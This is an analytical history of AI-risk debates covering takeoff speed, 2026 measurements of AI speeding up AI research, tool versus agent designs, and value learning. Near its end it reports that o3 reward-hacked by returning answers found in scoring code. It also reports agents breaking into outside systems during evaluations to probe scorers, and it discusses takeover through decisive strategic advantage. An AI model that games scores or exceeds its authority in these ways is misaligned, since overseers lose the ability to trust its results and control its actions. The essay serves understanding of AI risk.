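How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Counts of asteroids are good enough to decide how many telescopes to buy. In one poll, well-known AI researchers put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent. That estimate is good enough to justify paying a few people to study the question, since the study would still be worth its cost if the true figure were ten times lower. Müller and Bostrom drew much the same conclusion from their survey.

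Polls are much less help in choosing between causes. The 2008 participants gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and engineered pandemics 2 per cent, but a slightly different group of participants could have reversed that difference. None of these surveys included a question about how far a million dollars would reduce either risk, the figure Karnofsky had needed when deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute.

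## Would AI improve suddenly or gradually?

Surveys about when human-level AI would arrive did not settle what would happen next. Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. If it lasts for decades, researchers can study early systems and correct their mistakes. If it lasts a few days, they have to finish the safety work beforehand, and whoever runs the first superintelligent system may control everything else.

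### From Good to Yudkowsky

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, according to the online tracker Boys Who Cried AI.

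The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because the gains might shrink with each new machine. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, the scores never pass 120.

Yudkowsky explained why he expected a sudden takeoff, or "foom" in slang, in a 2008 exchange with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, which MIRI republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that in all earlier progress, the process making the improvements had hardly improved itself. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes have rarely made natural selection work better, though sexual reproduction is one exception. Human brains invented writing and science, yet we still have the same brain structure as the first farmers. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would be different, because improving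 its code would also make it better at programming.

Yudkowsky did not expect every innovation to have this effect. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would lead to an economy that doubled every seven years, since the brain would change only a little. But he thought the effect could be far larger with an AI that redesigned itself and ran millions of times faster than a brain. Häggström (2013), summarising the debate, wrote that in Yudkowsky's scenario an AI might become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

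One objection was that each further step might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had produced humans under roughly constant pressure without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is weak evidence about software, and he admitted that such analogies were "at best good for qualitative predictions".

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question as a simple equation:

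rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, by programmers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

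To see how the equation works, suppose a system starts with an ability of 1, its developers supply one unit of effort a year, and each extra point of ability takes ten units of effort.

- With constant effort, the system gains 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1 points, every year. It needs ten years to get from 1 to 2 and another twenty to get from 2 to 4.
- If the system does the research itself, effort can grow with its ability. At an ability of 2 it supplies two units a year and gains 0.2 points, and at 4 it gains 0.4. Every doubling takes about seven years.
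- Now suppose the system still does the research, but each doubling of ability makes the next point four times as hard to gain. At an ability of 2 it supplies two units, a point costs forty, and it gains only 0.05 points a year. Progress slows down even though the system is improving itself.

None of these is an explosion. The second gives steady exponential growth, like money at compound interest. For the growth rate to rise, effort has to increase faster than ability while difficulty stays about the same. This could happen if a better system also earned more money and its owner spent it on running more copies. If the number of copies doubles whenever ability doubles, total effort quadruples.

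| Assumption | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Effort grows with ability | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Effort grows with ability, difficulty with its square | 15 years | 60 years | 240 years |
| Effort grows with the square of ability | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last row, ability would become infinite after ten years. No real machine could reach infinite ability, so something would have to slow the growth, but the machine might be far beyond human ability by then.

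The equation clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so people can measure recalcitrance only by watching how much progress a given effort produces. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low partly because an AI might draw on a hardware overhang, meaning plenty of spare computers that a new program could start using at once, and a content overhang, meaning the books and websites it could read. A reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers had probably used up both already, and that each could give only a single boost. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on a huge increase in effort.

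### How one project could win

A fast takeoff would make a small lead very valuable. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. The leader is about 5 per cent more capable if ability doubles every seven years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader completes it before the other project's takeoff begins.

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to take over the world. The leader could use it to stop its rivals, either by persuading them or by breaking into their computers. This is why the Singularity Institute cared so much about the goals of the first superintelligence.

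Speed alone doesn't guarantee this result, because rivals might copy the leader's methods, or governments might notice and step in. The leader would also need a fast way to act on the physical world. Hanson thought information would usually leak long before one group got so far ahead.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors and a company called UberTool wanted their money. The company had found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it planned to keep the improvements secret until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

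The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, years before most people had heard of them. This seemed an ideal start for runaway improvement, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

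Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team had failed because too little of what it produced improved its ability to invent. A better mouse, for example, helps a programmer work without improving the programmer's brain.

Hanson also drew on history, counting three jumps in the growth rate of human population and production, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. These jumps seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, so he thought the next one might lead to an economy that doubled about every month, compared with roughly every twenty years at recent rates. That change would also be sudden by ordinary standards. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the whole economy would speed up together or one project would advance much faster than everyone else.

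Hanson listed conditions that make competition more or less equal. A winner gets further ahead if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The gap shrinks if competitors can copy one another, use the same standards, or need to buy parts from each other. Early life seems to have been a very unequal contest, because one form eliminated all trace of any other. Farming and industry were much less unequal. Hanson attributed this mostly to information leaking more easily, and he expected this to continue.

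Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. If changes to the way people think cause the big accelerations, writing should have caused farming, and science should have caused industry. Hanson found this implausible. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help with farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without much effect, and he guessed that industry could not begin until there were networks of specialists in a large enough economy. When Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this type to cause an acceleration if past ones had not.

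Hanson's evidence has limits too. Three jumps are a very small sample, and it is generous to call them "shared", since farmers displaced hunters and humans displaced other apes. Yudkowsky could also answer that history contains no example of a mind rewriting itself, so it can't show what would happen if one did. That is true, but it leaves him with little evidence for his own forecast.

### Copying a brain

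Hanson expected the next jump to come from whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report that followed a 2007 Oxford workshop. Emulation seemed a serious rival to AI because engineers could copy an intelligent system without discovering how intelligence works. They could practise on worms and mice first.

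Scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan each one under a microscope. Software would then turn the images into a map of the neurons and their connections, and work out how strong each connection is. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, so that it could sense and act.

The largest uncertainty was how much detail the model would need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple model of which neurons fire would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches would take 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry would take 10²⁵, ten million times the first figure. They thought that if computers kept improving at the usual rate, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the simplest of these models in about 2019 and for the most detailed in about 2044. It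 was also unclear whether a scan of dead tissue could show how a connection between living neurons behaves.

This work encouraged forecasters to judge how near human-level machines were by comparing computers with brains, even for AI that would not copy a brain. It also affected how sudden they expected the change to be. If computing power was the last obstacle, the first emulation would run slowly on one of the world's largest machines, and everybody would see faster ones coming. If neuroscience was the last obstacle, computers might be cheap by the time scientists made the final discovery. If the cost of computing halved every two years and that discovery came twenty years after the hardware for one emulation became affordable, the same money would run 1,024 of them. As Häggström explains, Hanson expected cheap copies of human minds to transform the labour market and the economy quickly,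 without anyone having to write a program that rewrites itself.

### What came instead

The systems that came to dominate AI learned mostly from human writing. Companies used enormous computing power to train very large neural networks to predict text, then trained them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This did not require scanning a brain, and no small group secretly built a superintelligence from a single brilliant idea.

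People found these systems useful long before any of them approached superintelligence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. These companies also had close rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. This looks more like Hanson's economy of toolmakers than like UberTool.

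Hanson was less accurate about how machines would acquire knowledge. He thought an intelligent system would need a vast amount of content, so he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Modern systems do need that content, but they got it by applying a general learning method to text that people had written for other purposes. This method worked far better than entering knowledge by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general ability. Yudkowsky had not foreseen it either, and has since written that deep learning became general much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

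A long period of useful, widely sold AI doesn't rule out a fast takeoff later. In Bostrom's equation, the system's contribution to its own improvement may be small for years and then exceed that of its human developers. The most relevant evidence is therefore how much AI now contributes to AI research.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* reports that Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by autumn 2026. On the narrow task of rewriting a training program to run faster, Claude's speedup had risen from threefold in mid-2025 to 52-fold. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and they measure parts of AI research rather than its overall speed.

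Outsiders had already warned against relying on Anthropic's judgement. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one of the company's risk reports and found that the report's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

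Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

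The estimate depends on the method. The first, third and fourth rows below are from Infobae, and the other two are from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Way of measuring | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
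| The same index in an earlier Anthropic document, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster.

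Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose researchers spend half of a project on their own work and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes their own work 12 times as fast, the project still takes 54 per cent of the original time, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

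The increase surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that the results from released models alone could be explained as a single jump followed by the usual pace, but that the unreleased models made this explanation much harder to believe.

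In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, meaning that the acceleration would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. In their model, better methods can make future discoveries easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps find them. Progress accelerates if the combined effect of a 1 per cent improvement in methods is to raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, but growth gradually slows if the increase is smaller.

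They then estimated the strength of the effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that each point had added 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived. They concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way, but that the effect seemed to be getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a type of evidence that METR distrusts.

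This paper appeared seven weeks before METR's assessment. The two findings are compatible because METR measured progress at a company that was still adding computers and staff, while the economists asked what would happen if those additions stopped. METR funded the economists' work and employs Cunningham, though most of his co-authors are at universities. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains how research can speed up even as discoveries become harder. An improvement that takes twice as much work arrives in half the time if four times as many people or programs share the work.

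Some research can't be done in parallel, because one experiment has to finish before anyone knows what to try next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay a runaway acceleration even after machines do all the research.

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In one test, according to the blog post *2027*, Astra cut the training time of a small language model by about 43 per cent. The test used short experiments with a clear score, the kind of work in which AI has advanced most easily.

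### What is still undecided

The process at these companies resembles a very fast research department more than the process Yudkowsky described. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that many AI agents, people and computers can together produce improvements that lead to further improvements, without any single program rewriting its own code. Nobody has shown that this process would continue with little human direction. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. If the missing ability is judgement about which experiments are worth running, progress on well-defined tasks may not supply it.

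METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. The difficulty of making discoveries might still grow faster than AI's ability to make them. Discoveries might also stay easy long enough for the last row of the table of doubling times to become a better guide than the second row.

The evidence on whether one project could pull far ahead is also mixed. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate, which is useful but far smaller than the 64-fold advantage that monthly doublings would give. However, Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close, and companies now have a reason to prevent them. Companies may use their best models for months before anyone else can, and Anthropic withheld its evidence partly to keep rivals from learning what was speeding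 it up.

Some of this uncertainty would be easy to reduce. Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI models as researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

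## Would advanced AI be a tool or an agent?

AI systems that help with AI research now write code, run it and decide what to try next. In 2012 Karnofsky expected developers to build more limited software, which would work out what to do and leave people to do it. This was the second of his three objections to the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky answered it himself.

### The map program

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. The program has no overall goal that tricking the driver would serve.

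Karnofsky described the difference between tools and agents as two steps:

1. Both calculate which action would produce the highest value of some measure, using a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

*Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked for a way to prevent human suffering and finds two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would start killing people, whereas a tool would only display it, and the user could choose the second.

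The institute had already discussed "oracles", machines that only answer questions. Karnofsky thought the institute was imagining an agent locked in a box, or one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. The tool he had in mind would have no goals. It might misunderstand a question and recommend something foolish, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

If such a tool were possible, nobody would need a perfect theory of Friendly AI in advance. Researchers could ask the tool how to build a safe agent, examine its predictions, and test a proposed goal before giving any machine the power to act on it. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one. Even Watson, which pressed its own buzzer on *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its best answers with their scores.

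Some people had already told Karnofsky that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and stop, leaving a better tool. Others had objected that collecting data is a kind of action. He suggested that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend what people should collect next.

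The third reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky agreed that this might happen, but doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply the institute's theory. He thought security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents would be a better defence.

He also complained that the institute's side assumed its conclusion. Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI, for example, defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

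### Yudkowsky's reply

In June 2012, Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a superhuman tool sounds safe mainly because people describe it in English. Programmers would have to turn "show the user a good plan" into mathematics, and they could make fatal mistakes there too.

He first argued that users may be unable to check a program's explanation of its advice. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, if a planning program predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check the prediction by reasoning about it. A user who follows such advice has to trust the program almost as much as if it had acted alone.

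The obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, forces the program to predict how its words will affect the reader, and it may then choose them for that effect. One LessWrong reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

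An invented example shows why human review might fail. A program considers a million plans, 1,000 of which are disastrous, and a careful reviewer would catch 999 of those. If the program displayed a plan at random, a disaster would get through only one time in a million. But the program displays the plan with the highest score, and if that score depends partly on how well the explanation satisfies the reviewer, the one disastrous plan the reviewer would miss, because its explanation is convincing, is much more likely to come first.

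Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky had made the calculation sound too easy. In the conversation with Tallinn that GiveWell published, Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Real route planners can't check every route, so they use shortcuts to find a good one. For harder problems, finding the shortcuts is most of the work. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and that some positions need all 20. A tool that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs, which is much harder to supervise than scoring a list of routes.

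His last argument was that people already build systems that act without human approval. Computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible.

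Yudkowsky thought tools might turn out to be the right choice, but he believed it would take the institute's kind of expertise to know. He did not claim that tools and agents were equally dangerous. He also objected to the charge of neglect, since prominent AI researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions and few of those researchers had thought of Karnofsky's.

### Inspecting a plan before using it

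Karnofsky then described a more exact procedure, using AIXI, Hutter's idealised model of intelligence. Programmers would build a practical approximation, have it calculate a plan, and print it in readable form. They would ask about the plan's effects and keep adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. Then they would carry it out by other means. After many successes, they could let the program do more by itself.

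Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was a poor starting point. It predicts only its own future inputs, so its goal can be about its sensor readings but not about events in the outside world. It might also represent the world in any form that predicts well, and nobody would know in advance how to translate that form into English.

The answer to even a simple question about a plan's effects depends on human values. Suppose a program produces a plan to rescue your grandmother from a burning house, and the plan destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that people value music, its summary may omit this loss. The program can't list every consequence, since any action has more than anyone could read. A useful summary therefore requires a model of what the user would want to hear about.

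Karnofsky thought developers had solved such problems before. Most drivers couldn't understand the inner workings of a map program, but a line on a map shows them what the program recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky replied that this was an unusually easy case. The winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily say why it recommended a particular film. Yudkowsky hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but guessed that this might cause 30 per cent of all the trouble. He and Karnofsky did not reach agreement.

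Yudkowsky's point about explanations answers part of the objection. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a very large number, and a tool that nobody trusted would still be useful for finding them. People can also try some recommendations on a small scale first. Karnofsky's tool would therefore be safe for some uses, but these exclude many of the ambitious plans for which people would most want a superintelligence.

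The argument from existing software proved a better forecast than Karnofsky's, but it does not answer his point about reckless developers. If competition leads people to build agents before they know how to make them safe, it may also lead them to ignore even a good theory of Friendly AI.

### Bostrom on oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated tools as one of four possible designs. The reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the other three: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of broad, long-term aims. Bostrom thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's, because the owner could ask questions with checkable answers. But he warned that an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner enormous power, which the owner might misuse.

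Bostrom expected problems with tool AI to arise when it searched for solutions. In one of his examples, researchers used an automated search to design a circuit to produce a steady oscillating signal without a capacitor, which such circuits normally need. The resulting circuit worked as a simple radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. This met the researchers' test but was not what they had in mind.

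The search used a feature of its surroundings that the researchers had overlooked, even though it was not an agent and had no plans or model of the laboratory. A far more powerful search might find a solution that met the test but harmed people. Bostrom also thought that a very sophisticated program might have to manage its own search, for instance by deciding what to investigate and how to get more computing power. It would then be planning actions in the world, even if its designers still called it a tool.

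The circuit is good evidence for the first danger but little evidence for the second. A program can search cleverly within a fixed time and on a fixed set of computers without trying to get more of either. Whether it tries depends on which actions it can consider and how its designers score them, so Karnofsky's distinction still matters. Bostrom nevertheless thought an openly agent-like design might sometimes be safer. He wrote that it could be "a way of increasing predictability and transparency", as quoted in a reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, since designers could at least see what the system was meant to value.

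### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who had joined FHI, developed a fuller alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could have superhuman ability at every task without building one general agent, by using many AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. To develop a vaccine, for example, one service might search the literature while a second proposed molecules, a third predicted side effects and a fourth checked the others' work for mistakes. People would decide what to make and whether to use it.

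Drexler's proposal also described self-improvement differently. Services that design algorithms, write code and run tests could speed up AI research, and that research would produce better services. The process might become very fast even though no program in it was trying to improve or preserve itself.

He also argued that a system can know about many subjects without having broad goals. A translation program may need to know about medicine, law and family life to translate well, but its task ends when it has produced the text. This is a more developed answer to Yudkowsky than the map program was, because it assumes that useful systems will need to know a great deal about the world.

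The main doubt about the services model is that it might not last. If one agent can develop a vaccine faster than a chain of services with people between them, companies will be tempted to use the agent. Combining services can also create new dangers, because each may do its job correctly while the whole system pursues a badly chosen target, as happens in human organisations. Drexler showed that superhuman ability does not logically require a single agent with a goal of its own, but that does not settle whether customers will pay for such an agent anyway.

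### Writing values in, or learning them

The institute's case also assumed that a machine would get its goals from its programmers. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described one proposed solution, which was to program an AI to want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control. Like Yudkowsky, they thought human values were too complex to specify easily, and they cited evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

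Bostrom called this the value-loading problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue a given value. A programmer who wants a machine to make people happy has to define happiness in code, and no programming language has a built-in command for happiness. If the programmer defines it in everyday words, those words need definitions too. Ultimately the programmer would have to express it in mathematics or in terms the computer can already process.

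Bostrom thought a superintelligent oracle that could answer any question in ordinary language would probably also have a decent grasp of what people meant. But he worried that this understanding might come too late. A machine that is still simple can't understand human values well enough to adopt them. By the time it can, it may already have another goal and resist attempts to change it.

One solution he considered was having the machine learn values. He imagined a description of some values sealed in an envelope. The machine's final goal is to fulfil those values, whatever they are. It can't read the description at first, but it can form beliefs about the contents by studying the people who wrote it. Its final goal stays the same while its understanding of that goal improves.

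Suppose, for example, that a gardening machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to its owner wanting the lawn paved. Paving is worth 10 if the owner wants it and −50 if not, and asking the owner subtracts 1 from the total.

| Action | Owner wants paving (60%) | Owner wants the lawn (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pave at once | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as the owner says | 9 | −1 | 5 |

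The machine asks because it is unsure what the owner wants and a mistake would be serious. If it were 99 per cent confident that the owner wanted paving, paving at once would be worth 9.4 and asking only 8.9, so it would pave without asking. The method therefore depends on the machine being no more confident than its evidence justifies.

Programmers would still have to specify what counts as evidence about the values described in the envelope. People often act against their own values, and what they say they want may depend on the question. Bostrom thought having an AI learn values was a promising approach, but in 2014 nobody knew how to state the problem precisely enough to program a solution.

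### From predicting text to taking action

Developers of modern language models did not have to write a definition of human values, because a network that learns to predict text also learns about people. It predicts stories, complaints, advice columns and court judgments better if it represents what people want and what upsets them, so it learns much of this before anyone trains it to be helpful.

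Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Most of the model's knowledge came from its earlier training, and a comparatively small amount of further training made it much better at using that knowledge to do what people asked.

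The first chatbots built from these models were close to Karnofsky's tools, because they displayed an answer and the user decided what to do with it. His impression that programmers judge intelligence by helpfulness was also perceptive, since developers often improved the two together. But unlike his map program, chatbots did not calculate the best action and then display the reasoning. Even their developers could not fully explain why a network gave a particular answer.

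Programmers could then easily turn these models into agents. A short program gives the model a task and a list of things it can do, such as searching the web or running code. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it, but this also meant they could join the two with very little work.

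Companies built agents because customers wanted finished work as well as advice. A programmer saves more time if the model edits the files, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Building agents did not require discovering a separate kind of machine with a goal built into it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that developers have added reasoning and agents to language models while staying on much the same technological path.

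The old distinction between tools and agents is harder to apply to today's models, because a lot depends on how they are set up. The same network can work as a tool in a chat window and as an agent when another program executes its commands. A LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, had already asked how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal.

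### Knowing what people want and doing it

Trained models usually do what their users mean, even when the instructions are vague. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug rarely has to tell it not to delete the program, although deleting it would remove the bug. Anthropic could not have Claude write most of its code if Claude regularly took requests absurdly literally. The early writers' examples of badly specified goals would have led many readers to expect much worse behavior than this.

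A model can represent human values accurately without those values controlling its behaviour. People have known since Darwin that natural selection favours those who leave the most descendants, yet most do not try to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a model may correctly predict what its user would want and still do something else that its training rewarded.

METR found examples of this in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to make programs run faster. In one, o3 found the answer that the scoring code had already calculated and returned it as its own. When METR asked whether the user intended such behaviour, o3 answered no, so the failure did not come from an inability to recognise what the user intended.

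A likely cause is that developers train agents partly by rewarding them for success on tasks that a computer can score. The score is a written goal of the kind Bostrom worried about, even though nobody has written down a complete set of values. If a test counts a program as correct whenever it prints the right number, training may reward a model for copying the number from somewhere it shouldn't look instead of computing it.

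Agents also exceeded their authority outside their assigned tasks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, so that failure was partly human error. METR investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

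That behaviour resembles instrumental convergence, since information about the scorer helps with almost any task that has a score. It shows that an agent with a narrow assignment can take harmful steps that nobody asked for, which is the risk Karnofsky hoped to avoid by having a person decide whether to act on the AI's plan. It does not show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own or would have tried to take over anything larger.

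Developers can still require a person to approve each command. But if an agent issues 1,000 commands overnight and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours. Reviewing only the risky commands is much faster, provided that a person or another program can identify them.

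## How AI moved to the front of the agenda, 2009 to 2016

In 2012 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent, and no large funder had made AI risk a priority. Four years later Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would put more senior staff time into AI risk than into any other cause. Several groups, starting with the researchers in Oxford, made separate decisions that led to this, for different reasons.

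### A chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that this chapter soon grew too long, because the risks from self-improving machines turned out to be a much larger subject than FHI had expected. It eventually became the whole book. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts while its members also wrote their own papers.

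FHI could also take up a new subject, because its research on human enhancement was ending around 2010. The staff had concluded that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. A European Union project had paid for much of the enhancement research, and someone at FHI complained online that without unrestricted money the institute had to chase academic grants for less important topics. In 2011 James Martin's school at Oxford agreed to support research on long-range technological change, a brief that suited work on AI, and it provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014.

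In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose new company, DeepMind, hoped to build general AI. Later that year and in 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical research on making AI safe.

In December 2012 Oxford hosted the annual conference of researchers working on artificial general intelligence, and FHI followed it with a meeting on the possible effects of such machines. In September 2013 the institute brought philosophers and computer scientists together again. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the main address. By the time Bostrom's book came out, FHI's philosophers therefore knew some of the people who built AI.

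According to Sandberg, FHI turned to AI because the problem looked bigger the longer its researchers worked on it. He is an insider writing years later and may make the choice look tidier than it was. But FHI made that choice before the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, so the breakthrough can't have been the cause.

### How effective altruists came to existential risk

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long 2016 memo from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalls getting to know people in 2007, among them Michael Vassar and the researcher Carl Shulman, who already thought that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good. They pointed him to *Astronomical Waste*. He called them "pre-effective-altruists" because the name did not exist yet and because altruism did not seem to him to be their main interest. The blogs he associated with them were mostly about rationality.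 The common account that effective altruism began with global poverty and came to existential risk later describes Giving What We Can fairly well, but not this group.

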